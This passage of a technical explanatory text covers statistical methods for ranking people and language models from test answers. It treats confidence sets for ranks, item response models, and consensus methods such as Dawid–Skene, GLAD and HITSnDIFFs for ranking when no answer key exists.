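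### How certain the PISA rankings are

Mogstad and colleagues applied their method to the 2018 PISA reading scores of 36 OECD countries. Estonia came first with 523 points, and the marginal confidence set for its rank is 1 to 5. The simultaneous sets are 1 to 6 for Estonia, 1 to 7 for Canada and Finland, and 1 to 12 for Korea, which came fifth. At the bottom, Mexico and Colombia share places 35 and 36. Given the data, seven countries could be in the top three and five in the bottom three. Mogstad and colleagues conclude that the ranking is fairly informative at both ends.

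The middle of the list is much less certain. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), which describes software for these methods, ranks 37 countries by their 2018 mathematics scores. The United Kingdom came 13th, but its true rank could be anywhere from 7 to 23. Twelve countries could belong in the top five. Poland took fifth place with 515.6 points, ahead of Switzerland with 515.3, but both scores have standard errors of more than 2.5 points. Assuming the errors are independent, the chance that Poland is really ahead is about 53%.

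Countries are easier to rank than individual people because PISA tests at least 5,000 students in most of them. On a scale where students' standard deviation is 100 points, the 20-item test above has a standard error of about 45 points for a single student. If 37 people took that test, the confidence set for the middle person's rank would exclude only one or two places at each end of the ranking.

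Mogstad and colleagues also found that a ranking of the 50 largest commuting zones in the United States was almost uninformative. They ranked the zones by how much an extra year of childhood there raises the later income of children from poorer families, estimated from families who moved. Seattle came first, but the simultaneous set for its rank ran from 1 to 44, and they could not exclude any of the 50 zones from the top five.

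### Posterior rank probabilities and shrunken estimates

A Bayesian analysis more directly gives the probability that each person has each rank, given the data and the prior. The computer ranks the respondents in each draw from the posterior distribution and counts how often each person gets each rank. The last column of the table above shows the results for the five people, with a standard normal prior. Lev comes first in 79% of the draws.

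This is more informative than "1 to 3", but it depends on the prior. A confidence set keeps its 95% guarantee whatever the true abilities are, as long as the estimates and standard errors are sound. Both calculations here treat the item parameters as known, so they can leave out the uncertainty in those parameters. Drawing the item parameters from their posterior along with the abilities corrects this.

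Estimates that use a prior can also reverse the order of people who answered different numbers of items, as the posterior mode did with four and ten items. With a standard normal prior, the posterior mean is roughly the maximum likelihood estimate multiplied by I/(I + 1), where I is the respondent's total information. Quinn, with an estimate of 1.00 from 20 items (I = 5), drops to 0.83, while Rosa, with 0.95 from 80 items (I = 20), drops only to 0.90 and moves ahead. If their estimates were instead −1.00 and −0.95, Quinn would move ahead of Rosa, because a shorter test is also weaker evidence of low ability.

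Neither order is reliable here, since the posterior probability that Rosa is better is only 56% in the first case. Over a long list, the choice of estimate affects the ranking systematically. People with few answers have the noisiest estimates, so maximum likelihood puts too many of them at the very top and the very bottom. Shrinkage moves their estimates towards the middle, which makes it hard for a talented person with few answers to come first. A leaderboard can reduce these problems by requiring a minimum number of items and printing the confidence sets next to the ranks.

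### When a single order exists

All of this assumes that a true order exists. The isotonic model is the weakest assumption that guarantees one. It requires that respondents can be ranked so that, on every item, the true probability of a correct answer never falls as we move up the ranking.

The survey *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2025) calls this the most general model in which the order of the respondents is unambiguous. The 1PL, 2PL and 3PL all satisfy it if every discrimination is positive. It doesn't require logistic curves or any relationship between items. If one respondent is better at some items and another is better at others, their order depends on which items we consider more important.

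The survey measures the error of an estimated order as the sum of squared cell-by-cell differences between two versions of the true table, one with its rows sorted by the estimated order and the other with its rows sorted by the true order. Swapping two nearly identical respondents adds almost nothing to this error, but it lowers a rank correlation as much as swapping two neighbours who are far apart in ability.

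For n respondents and d items, the smallest error that any method can guarantee in the worst case is of the order

n^(2/3) × √d + n

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Dividing by the n × d cells gives 1/(n^(1/3) × √d) + 1/d per cell. Four times as many items halve the first term, whereas it takes eight times as many respondents to do the same. Once n is larger than about d^(3/2), which is 1,000 respondents for 100 items, the second term dominates and further respondents hardly help.

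Other respondents' answers help us rank a person because they show which items separate people. For example, suppose 1,000 workers answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Half are good workers, who are right 80% of the time on 100 of the questions and guess on the rest, and half are poor workers, who guess on every question. A good worker gets about 30 more answers right than a poor one, but chance alone makes two raw scores differ by about 70, so raw scores put the good worker ahead only about two times in three. However, each of the 100 useful questions gets about 650 correct answers, far more than the 500 or so that guessing would produce. Once we have found those questions, the workers' scores on them separate the two groups almost perfectly.

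*Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen, 2023) turns this idea into a general algorithm. The algorithm starts with the comparisons that can be made with confidence. Once it has placed a group of respondents between a better group and a worse one, it drops the items on which those two groups perform about equally, since such items cannot separate the people in between. It then weights the remaining items by the main pattern in the answers, compares the people in the group again, and repeats. It reaches the best possible rate in a reasonable running time, which researchers had doubted was possible.

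If nine-tenths of the answers are missing, the first term of the error grows nearly sevenfold and the second tenfold. This result assumes that the gaps are random, which is doubtful when crowd workers choose their own tasks. The formulas describe how the error grows in the worst case, so they can't replace a standard error for a particular test.

### Several abilities

The isotonic model fails if the items need different abilities. Suppose Sara has a reading ability of 1.0 and an algebra ability of 0, and Tom has 0.2 and 0.6. A test that weights the two abilities equally gives Sara 0.5 and Tom 0.4. A test that gives algebra twice as much weight as reading gives Sara 0.33 and Tom 0.47. Adding more items in the same mix makes the estimates more precise, but the weighting is still just as arbitrary.

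A test may measure several abilities if items of the same kind have a high Q3 (the correlation of their residuals) or if different parts of the test rank people differently. Some disagreement between rankings is normal because the estimates contain noise. In a standard normal population, estimates from two sets of 20 well-targeted items that measure the same ability should correlate at about 0.83. If the algebra and reading estimates from two such sets correlate at only 0.5, the underlying abilities correlate at about 0.5/0.83 = 0.6. That is too low for one ranking to represent both, so the researcher should report two rankings or combine the abilities with openly stated weights.

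### Items that favour one group

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people from two groups with the same ability have different chances of answering it correctly. A difference in the groups' average success is not enough to show DIF, since one group may be more able. In uniform DIF, the same group has the advantage at every ability level. In nonuniform DIF, the size of the advantage, and sometimes its direction, changes with ability.

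If 5 items on a 20-item test, where every item has a = 1, are half a unit harder for students who take the test in their second language, those students' ability estimates are about 0.125 too low. A second-language student then ranks above an equally able first-language classmate about 42% of the time instead of 50%. Lengthening the test to 2,000 items in the same proportions lowers this to about 2%, because the noise nearly vanishes but the bias remains.

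To find DIF, researchers match people on ability and compare the groups item by item. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure divides people into bands by total score and combines each band's odds ratio. If 60 of 100 native speakers and 45 of 100 second-language students in a band get an item right, the odds ratio is (60 × 55)/(40 × 45) = 1.83. In a 1PL this corresponds to a difficulty gap of ln 1.83, or about 0.6. Researchers can also estimate the item's parameters separately in each group, using other items to put both groups on one scale.

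Both methods need some items that are fair. If every item were half a unit harder for one group, the matched comparisons would show no difference, and that group would look less able. A flagged item may still be fair. A word problem that requires good reading is fair if the test is meant to measure reading, so whether to remove it depends on what the ranking is for.

### Response sets without common items

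When two classes' tests share no items or students, the answers alone cannot show how students in one class rank against students in the other, but the software may still produce a ranking. If it assumes that both classes have an average ability of 0, it will rank the average student in a weak class equal to the average student in a strong one. That assumption is reasonable only if students were assigned to the classes at random.

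To check whether all respondents can be compared, one can draw a line from each respondent to every item they answered. If the resulting network falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own ranking, and comparisons between pieces rest entirely on assumptions. The model's fit doesn't reveal this problem.

Linking two classes through only a few common items is also risky. If two classes of 30 share one item, each class's estimate of its difficulty has a standard error of at least 0.37, so the gap between the classes is uncertain by at least 0.52. This error shifts a whole class up or down, and adding items that only one class takes doesn't reduce it. Ten common items would reduce it to about 0.16. They would also let the researcher compare the difficulties estimated in the two classes, which should differ only by a constant shift, within their errors. An item that doesn't fit this pattern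 probably favours one class, and the researcher should stop using it as a link.

### Ability and speed in language models

A model can include a second trait and still rank people by the first. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, do this for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One equation, similar to the 2PL, gives the probability of a correct answer from ability. The other predicts the logarithm of the reasoning's length in tokens (the pieces of words that language models write) from a trait they call speed. Higher speed means fewer tokens. The statistical model estimates the correlation ρ between the two traits together with its other parameters.

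The correlation between ability and speed lets length contribute to the ability estimate. With a standard normal population, the prior contributes 1 unit of information if there is no data on length and 1/(1 − ρ²) units if speed is known precisely. For ρ = −0.8, the value Xu and colleagues used in their simulations, this is 2.8 units. The extra 1.8 units are about as much information as seven well-targeted logistic items with a = 1 provide.

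They tested open-source language models of up to 32 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems, with 138 entries left after they removed those that never answered correctly. The estimated correlation was strongly negative on all four sets, and stronger on harder ones, so the more able language models wrote longer reasoning. Including length changed many ranks on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems:

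| Language model | Correct answers | Average reasoning length in tokens | Order by ordinary IRT | Order with length included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15 | 5,168 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 14 | 5,922 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | 3 | 3 |

The orders include only these three models. Instruct overtook Thinking despite having one fewer correct answer. Length alone did not determine the order, since Qwen3-32B produced the most text and stayed last.

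The best evidence for the new estimates is that they predict held-out answers more accurately. Xu and colleagues estimated abilities from four fifths of 100 competition problems and predicted the answers to the rest, with an average error of 0.183 when they included response length and 0.269 when they did not. They also split 500 easier problems into five sets and found that the estimated abilities varied less from set to set when they included length (a total variance of 2.01 against 2.34). This is weaker evidence, because a language model's habit of writing at length is stable across sets of problems, and adding any stable habit to an estimate would make it more consistent, whether or not the habit reflects ability.

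The method shrinks each ability estimate towards what is typical for language models with similarly long reasoning. That is sensible for predicting performance, but two language models with identical answers can get different ranks because one writes more. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some language models reason at length and still get hard problems wrong, which conflicts with the assumption that reasoning length and ability are correlated in the same way for all models. Such a language model would rank too high. In a contest where developers can adjust the length of the reasoning, it would be safer to rank by the answers alone and report speed in a separate column.

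## Estimating ability when the correct answers are unknown

Without an answer key, we can't score responses as correct (1) or incorrect (0), as the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL models require. The problem looks circular because we could work out the right answers by giving more weight to able people's responses, but we need the right answers to identify those people.

We can estimate people's ability from how often their answers agree. People who know the answer to a question give the same one, while guesses are spread over the options. Someone who often agrees with others therefore probably knows a lot, as long as the others aren't all making the same mistakes.

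### What matching answers reveal

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, turned this idea into cultural consensus theory. They wrote for anthropologists who question informants about shared knowledge, such as which diseases are contagious, without knowing the accepted answers or which informants are well informed. The theory assumes that the same answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that all questions are equally difficult. Each person therefore has a single probability D, called their competence, of knowing the answer to any question. A person who doesn't know an answer picks one of the L options at random.

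Two people with competences D₁ and D₂ can give the same answer in several ways:

- Both know it, with probability D₁D₂.
- One knows it and the other guesses it, with probability D₁(1 − D₂)/L + D₂(1 − D₁)/L.
- Both guess and happen to pick the same option, with probability (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)/L.

Adding these up gives

probability of a match = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

The answer key doesn't appear in this formula, so we can estimate the product D₁D₂ from the match rate M alone, as (LM − 1)/(L − 1).

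For example, Uma, Vik and Wendy answer the same true-false questions, so L = 2.

| Pair | Match rate | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| Uma and Vik | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Uma and Wendy | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Vik and Wendy | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Multiplying the two products that include Uma and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of her competence, 0.72 × 0.54/0.48 = 0.81. Her competence is therefore 0.9, which makes Vik's 0.8 and Wendy's 0.6. Two people would not be enough, because their single match rate gives one equation with two unknowns.

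Uma and Vik disagree on about 14 questions in every 100. With the answer key, we would find Uma right on 9.5 of these on average and Vik on 4.5. Without it, we can compare their answers with Wendy's. She gets 80% of the answers right, counting lucky guesses, so on average she agrees with Uma on 8.5 of the 14 and with Vik on 5.5. After 100 questions, the chance of ranking Uma above Vik is about 91% with the key and about 79% with only Wendy's answers, ignoring ties. If more people answer, we can compare any two of them using everyone else's answers, which together come closer to the key.

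With more than three people, there are more equations than unknowns. Chance makes the equations slightly inconsistent, so software looks for the competences that fit them best overall.

The answer key is then estimated by a vote weighted by competence. On true-false questions, the vote of a person with competence D has a weight of ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)), the logarithm of their odds of answering correctly. The weights are 2.94 for Uma, 2.20 for Vik and 1.39 for Wendy. If Uma answers "false" and the other two answer "true", "true" wins by 3.58 to 2.94, but the odds that it is correct are only 1.9 to 1.

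### How well consensus replaces a key

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-false general knowledge questions. Competences estimated only from matches between students' answers correlated at 0.93 with their scores from the answer key, corrected for guessing. In two multiple-choice university exams, the correlations were 0.98 (60 students) and 0.89 (35 students). Consensus can therefore largely replace the key, although scores from the key are themselves only estimates of ability.

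The method also worked with four of the students, two strong and two weak. It recovered 37 of the 40 correct answers, including all 28 that it gave a probability above 99%. The three errors were on questions where the students split two against two. The weight of the best student's answer almost equaled that of the other three students' answers combined.

If the average competence is 0.7, nine people are enough to determine the answers to 95% of true-false questions with 99% confidence. If it is 0.5, 23 people are needed. These sample sizes apply to estimating the answer key, not to ranking people. When everyone in a group knows nearly everything, the key can be estimated reliably, but people hardly differ in competence. A researcher should therefore test whether competences differ at all before ranking anyone. Adding questions improves the ranking, and open questions help more than true-false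 ones, because two people who don't know an answer rarely write down the same wrong one. Romney and colleagues found that it took about five true-false questions to match the reliability of one open question.

The data can also show whether the group shares a single answer key. If it does, each entry in the table of match rates, once corrected for guessing, is the product of two competences, so one pattern explains nearly all of the table. Factor analysis finds the strongest patterns and measures the size of each by its eigenvalue. For the 41 students, the largest eigenvalue was 13.95 and the next was 2.71. A common rule, which *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* applies to beliefs about food, requires the largest eigenvalue to be at least three times the next. All competences should also be positive.

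The least realistic assumption is that all questions are equally difficult. Simulations by Romney and colleagues suggested that moderate violations do little harm, though a few very unusual questions can produce misleading results. *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling for Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (Oravecz, Anders and Batchelder, 2013) presents a version of the model that allows for differences between questions as well as between people, and can use background information about both.

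### Confusion matrices

Cultural consensus theory also assumes that people who don't know an answer guess evenly among the options, but many people favor certain answers. For example, one doctor may overlook a symptom that another reports too readily. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for patient records, where the patient's true response to a question may be unavailable.

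Their model gives each person a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true category and one column for each label the person can give. Each entry is the probability that the person gives that label to an item of that true category. The model also includes the prevalence of each category, its share of all items. It has no parameters for item difficulty.

The EM algorithm estimates everything by alternating two calculations:

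1. For each item, multiply the prevalence of each category by the probabilities of all the labels the item received, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives the probability that each category is the true one.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractions of items, and recompute the prevalences and each person's confusion matrix from them.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example with two categories, the first with a prevalence of 20%.

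| Person | Right on category 1 | Right on category 2 | Label given to one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 60% | 1 |
| B | 65% | 70% | 1 |
| C | 90% | 80% | 2 |

The probabilities for the item are 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. Category 2 therefore has a probability of 89%, although two of the three people chose category 1. The low prevalence of category 1 explains only part of this, since category 2 would still have a probability of 66% if the two categories were equally common.

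A confusion matrix contains several numbers, so it doesn't directly give a ranking. One solution is to compute each person's expected share of correct labels, but that share depends on the mix of items. If 20% of items are in category 1, A gets 63% right and B gets 69%. If 80% are in category 1, A gets 72% right and B gets 66%, so their order reverses.

People who don't look at the items can also have a high share of correct labels. Suppose someone labels a random 90% of items as category 1 and the rest as category 2. If 90% of the items really are in category 1, this person is right 82% of the time, but their labels provide no information. The two rows of their confusion matrix are the same, so in the model their labels have no effect on the estimated categories. Conversely, a person who reliably swaps two categories scores zero but provides as much information as an expert. Before ranking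 people, a researcher has to decide whether ability means giving correct labels or giving informative ones.

The raters can also be AI models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the Dawid–Skene model when several language models label the same items and probably have different systematic biases. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies it to two language models. As with the two people above, two models are too few to determine the confusion matrices from their labels alone. The study therefore starts the algorithm from 400 human labels and uses a prior that favours accurate raters.

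### Adding difficulty

The Dawid–Skene model treats every item in a category as equally hard. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, instead gives each person an ability α and each item an ease β, which is always positive. For items with two options,

probability of a correct label = σ(αβ)

On an item with β = 1, people with abilities of α = 2 and α = 1 answer correctly 88% and 73% of the time. On a harder item with β = 0.25, this falls to 62% and 56%. Because each person has a single α, people can be ranked directly by it.

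GLAD is a 2PL in which every item has a difficulty of 0 and β is the discrimination. On a hard item, everyone's chance of success is therefore close to 50%. People with positive ability always stay above 50%, so GLAD cannot describe a question that most of them get wrong. The 1PL can, because a person with θ = 1 has only a 12% chance on an item with b = 3.

In one simulation, 50 people labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone labelled the easy images correctly. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the images wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for the majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues report 25 good labellers for every bad one, but the ratio must have been the reverse, because the majority vote of 48 labellers who are each 95% accurate would almost never be wrong. GLAD therefore had this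 advantage with a crowd in which nearly everyone was close to guessing on the hard images.

The gain was smaller on real data. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were of the kind that shows enjoyment. GLAD agreed with two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for the majority vote. In other experiments, where the answers were simulated from the GLAD model, the estimated abilities came closer to the true ones as the number of labellers rose from 4 to 20.

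### The logistic models without a key

Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, fit the ordinary 1PL, 2PL and 3PL without a key. Their method works as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional key. Give each person a starting ability between −1 and 1 according to how often they agree with it, and each item a starting difficulty according to how divided the votes are.
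2. In the trait step, hold the key fixed and improve the abilities and item parameters slightly, using variational inference.
3. In the label step, hold the abilities and item parameters fixed and compute the probability that each option is the correct answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, in their experiments 10,000 times.

The provisional key gives each answer a probability of being correct, so an answer with a probability of 70% counts as 70% right and 30% wrong in the next estimate of ability.

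For the 1PL with two options, the label step is a vote that weights each person's answer by θ − b. Suppose three people of ability 2 choose A and six people of ability 0.5 choose B. If the item's difficulty is 0, the totals are 6 for A and 3 for B, so the odds in favour of A are e³, or about 20 to 1. If the difficulty is 1, the weaker people have negative weights because they are more likely to be wrong than right. Their votes for B then count as evidence for A, and the odds rise to e⁶, or about 400 to 1. The model can therefore favour a minority's answer when the people in that minority are reliable on other items.

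Many labelling tasks have more than two options. Wullschleger and colleagues' simpler version spreads the probability of a wrong answer evenly over the wrong options. Their other version adds a confusion matrix for each person and lets ability vary by category, with a person's overall ability being the average over the categories.

### The same answers with the ranking reversed

When items have two options and the key is unknown, the 1PL and 2PL have a second solution that fits equally well. If we reverse every answer in the key and change the sign of every ability and difficulty, the probability of each response stays the same. For example, someone with θ = 1.5 has a 73% chance of giving the keyed answer to an item with a = 1 and b = 0.5. After the reversal, θ is −1.5 and b is −0.5, so the person has a 27% chance of giving the new keyed answer and still a 73% chance of giving the old one.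 This also reverses the ranking of the people, and collecting more answers can't determine which ranking is right.

GLAD and the match-rate formula have the same symmetry. Competences of −0.9, −0.8 and −0.6 would give Uma, Vik and Wendy the same match rates as before. Cultural consensus theory avoids the problem by ruling out negative competence.

Wullschleger and colleagues rely on starting the algorithm from the majority vote, which puts it close to the solution in which most people are mostly right. They argue that a reversal is likely only if more than half of the labels are wrong, and that the data would then be uninformative anyway. The second claim is too strong, because consistently wrong labels contain as much information as consistently right ones, and a few items with known answers are enough to show whether the labels are reversed.

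### Results on six data sets

Wullschleger and colleagues tested the models on six sets of crowd labels that also have expert-confirmed answers. Dopanim contains photographs of animals that look alike. In MusicGenres, people identified the genre of a piece of music. In SentimentPolarity, they judged whether a film review was positive, and in RTE, whether one statement follows from another. CIFAR10H and CIFAR10N contain small photographs of everyday objects and animals.

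They first compared each model with the same model fitted to the true labels, using the correlation between the two sets of estimates:

- **Ability** came out almost the same with and without the key for all three models, except on CIFAR10N.
- **Difficulty** was less precise and less consistent, especially for the 2PL and 3PL on CIFAR10H.
- **Discrimination** was harder to recover than difficulty.
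- **Guessing** was the hardest of all to recover.

This order helps ranking, which needs only the abilities. It also matches results with a known key, where a poor estimate of c often has little effect on how people are ranked. Two features of CIFAR10N probably contributed to its poor result. It has only three labels per photograph, compared with 51 in CIFAR10H, so its provisional key is less certain. Its annotators were also similar in accuracy, with a standard deviation of six percentage points, so small errors can change their ranking.

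Agreement with the supervised model is a limited test because both fits use the same answers and so share the same chance errors. Their correlation is probably higher than the correlation of either with true ability. On CIFAR10H, the majority vote is already right for 99.2% of photographs, so the models had nearly the correct answer key from the start. MusicGenres is a harder test because the majority was right on only 70% of the pieces, less than the average annotator's 73%, but the model still recovered the annotators' abilities.

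The study doesn't compare the estimated abilities with a simpler measure, such as how often each person agrees with the majority, so it is unclear how much the models improve the ranking of people.

Such a comparison exists for the correct answers. The table gives F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms and are close to the share of correct labels in these data.

| Data set | Options | Annotators | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | 1PL | 1PL with confusion matrices |
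|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim | 15 | 20 | 5.0 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.846 |
| MusicGenres | 10 | 44 | 4.2 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.796 | 0.786 |
| SentimentPolarity | 2 | 203 | 5.6 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| RTE | 2 | 164 | 10.0 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.919 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR10H | 10 | 2,571 | 51.4 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR10N | 10 | 747 | 3.0 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.915 |

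One of the logistic models had the best F1 score on four of the six data sets, but only by a small margin over the next-best method. Confusion matrices helped most on Dopanim, where people confuse particular pairs of species. Dawid–Skene did worse than the majority vote on CIFAR10N, where it has to estimate 90 error rates for each annotator from about 200 labels on average, which is probably too few.

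Wullschleger and colleagues also replaced the labels of up to half of the Dopanim annotators with random ones. Dawid–Skene did better than the logistic models when there were a few random annotators and worse when there were many. All the models improved relative to the majority vote as the number of random annotators grew. This shows that the methods can cope with people who answer carelessly, but random errors rarely agree, and errors that people share are more dangerous.

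### When most people are wrong

One of the 40 general-knowledge questions stated that an actor named Burton was the star of *Spartacus*. That is false, but most of the 41 students answered "true", so the consensus method adopted that answer and marked the students who had answered correctly as wrong.

One such error in 40 hardly affects a ranking, but a larger number can reverse it. Suppose 10 of 40 questions fool nearly everyone, and we score people by their agreement with the majority. An expert who answers all 40 correctly agrees with the majority on only 30. Someone who gets 80% of the 30 ordinary questions right and gives the majority's wrong answer to the other 10 agrees on 24 + 10 = 34, and ranks higher. A weighted vote can correct this if there are enough experts and they stand out on the ordinary questions, but a lone expert in a large crowd will usually be outvoted.

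The simplest protection against shared errors is to include some items with known answers. In GLAD, the researcher can fix the labels of those items in advance, which improves the ability estimates and, in turn, the estimates of the remaining labels. The known items should include some that most people get wrong, since easy items can't reveal shared errors.

Another option is to ask people how they expect others to answer. Someone who knows that Burton wasn't in the film may also know that many people think he was, whereas those who think he was tend to expect others to agree. An answer that is more common than people predicted is therefore more likely to be right than its share of the votes suggests. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) presents a model that uses these predictions and works even on a single question, whereas cultural consensus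 theory needs several. However, everyone has to answer an additional question for each item.

### Copied answers

Copying violates the assumption that people answer independently, and it can distort the estimates more than guessing does. Suppose Uma and Wendy answer as before, with competences of 0.9 and 0.6, and Xavier copies all of Wendy's answers. Uma matches Wendy and Xavier on 77% of the questions each, and Wendy and Xavier match each other on 100%. The estimated product of competences is therefore 0.54 for each pair that includes Uma and 1 for Wendy and Xavier. Solving the equations gives Wendy and Xavier a competence of 1 and Uma, the most competent of the three, a competence of 0.54.

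With only three people, the researcher can't detect the copying from the match rates, because three unknowns can be chosen to fit three equations exactly. With more people, Wendy and Xavier would match far more often than expected from their agreement with everyone else, and the researcher could then keep only one of them.

People can make the same errors without cheating. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which annotators marking names in a text tended to overlook the same difficult ones, so they agreed even where they were wrong. Language models derived from the same original model can also make the same mistakes, so a ranking based on agreement may favour the family with the most models on the list. Keeping one model per family, or giving each family a single vote, reduces the problem.

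### When people disagree for good reasons

All these methods treat a person who often disagrees with the consensus as less able. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that the estimates may therefore be biased against annotators whose views are valid but not shared by the majority.

*Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a task in which ten people read 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration and marked those they considered racist. All ten agreed that 23.8% of the comments were not racist and that 5.2% were, and they disagreed about the rest. One person marked 379 comments as racist and another marked 1,575, so these two disagreed on at least 1,196. Whatever answer key we choose, at least one of them counts as wrong on 598 or more comments, about a fifth of the total.

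Cucco and colleagues reversed the usual roles by treating the comments as respondents, with racism as their latent trait, and the annotators as items. An annotator's threshold is then the severity at which they start to call a comment racist, and their discrimination parameter is how consistently they follow the scale. One annotator can therefore be stricter than another without either being rated as less able.

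The model also sorts annotators into groups, each with its own scale, and infers the number of groups from the data. It found one group of six people and one of four. The two groups' severity scores for the comments correlated at 0.60 and differed most on comments with political content. The annotators had similar social backgrounds, and nothing outside their answers confirms that the groups are real, so the division may look different with other people.

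### When there is no common answer

Sometimes a group has no shared answer key. Romney and colleagues studied how people in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases. When 24 informants said which diseases were contagious, the strongest pattern in the match rates accounted for 69% of the variance and the next for 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. When 23 of them said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, the two strongest patterns accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first. No single pattern emerged among the other 12 either. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines, so a ranking of their competence would have been meaningless, although software would still have produced one.

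Some groups of respondents have more than one shared answer key. *The Interval Consensus Model* gives the example of words such as "seldom", to which different groups may attach different probabilities, but its model assumes a single group. The model in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) allows more than one consensus truth for answers on a continuous scale. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) introduces a model for respondents who fall into subsets with incompatible consensus beliefs. It also uses descriptions from a neural network to predict a group's beliefs about things that its members haven't judged yet.

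With several groups, competence measures how well a person knows their own group's answer key. Someone with a competence of 0.9 in one group can't be ranked against someone with 0.7 in another, so the researcher should report a separate ranking for each group.

On factual questions, though, at most one group can be right. If half of a class learned a formula with a mistake in it, the model will find two groups with different answer keys, and the answers alone can't show which formula is correct. The teacher has to check at least one question on which the groups differ.

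## Ranking respondents from their shared answers alone

When the answer key is missing, most methods estimate it, and the logistic models also estimate item parameters. Chen and colleagues propose HITSnDIFFs, which ranks respondents from a record of who chose which option, without estimating the key or item parameters. The options can differ from item to item, so the method suits questions that students write for each other. The Dawid–Skene model is unsuitable for such questions because it needs the same categories on every item.

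### What error-free answers look like

Chen and colleagues start from an ideal case in which a more able person never chooses a worse option than a less able one. Suppose four people answer three items with two options each, and nobody knows which options are right. Their answers can be put in a table with a row for each person and a column for each option, with a 1 wherever a person chose that option.

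| Person | Answers | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yara | AAA | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Zane | AAB | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Iris | ABB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Theo | BBB | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Consider a table with a row for each person and a column for each answer option, with a one wherever a person chose that option. The table has the consecutive ones property if its rows can be ordered so that the ones in every column form an unbroken run. If the answers are error-free, ordering the rows by ability always achieves this. Suppose two people chose the same option and someone between them in ability chose a different one. Someone must have made an error, because the person in the middle did better than the more able of the two if their option was better, and worse than the less able one if it was worse.

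The reverse also holds when everyone answers every item. Each item then divides the sorted list into blocks, one per option, and the order of the blocks ranks the options from best to worst. In the example, this leaves only two possible keys, AAA and BBB. The key ABB, for instance, is ruled out because Theo would beat Yara on items 2 and 3 but lose to Yara on item 1.

In the ideal case, the graded response model has unlimited discrimination, so everyone between two neighbouring thresholds is certain to choose the same option. With discrimination a = 50, someone 0.1 above a threshold has a 99.3% chance of reaching the category just above it or a better one, compared with 55% for a = 2.

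Real answers are almost never this orderly. If two people at θ = 1 and θ = −1 answer an item with a = 2 and b = 0, the weaker person gets it right and the stronger one gets it wrong about 1.4% of the time. Over 100 such items, the chance that this never happens is only 24%, even for a single pair of people this far apart in ability. Chen and colleagues argue for studying the ideal case because a sound method should at least get the easy version of the problem right. That is a reasonable minimum, but a method can meet it and still do badly on noisy answers.

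### Averaging back and forth

The name comes from HITS, Jon Kleinberg's algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. Applied to answers, HITS would set a person's score to the sum of the weights of the options they chose, and an option's weight to the sum of the scores of the people who chose it. Repeating the two steps gives higher scores to people who agree with many others. In the example, Zane and Iris would tie for first and Yara and Theo for last, because people in the middle share the most answers with everyone else.

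HITSnDIFFs replaces both sums with averages. An option's weight is the average score of the people who chose it, and a person's score is the average weight of the options they chose. Doing both steps at once amounts to multiplying the scores by an update matrix U, whose entries show how much of one person's new score comes from each person's old score. To find an entry, take every option that both people chose, add up 1 divided by the number of its choosers, and divide by the number of items the first person answered. Yara and Zane share option 1A, which three people chose, and 2A, which two people chose, so the entry is (1/3 + 1/2)/3 = 5/18. The whole matrix, in eighteenths, is:

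| New score of | Yara | Zane | Iris | Theo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yara | 11 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Zane | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Iris | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
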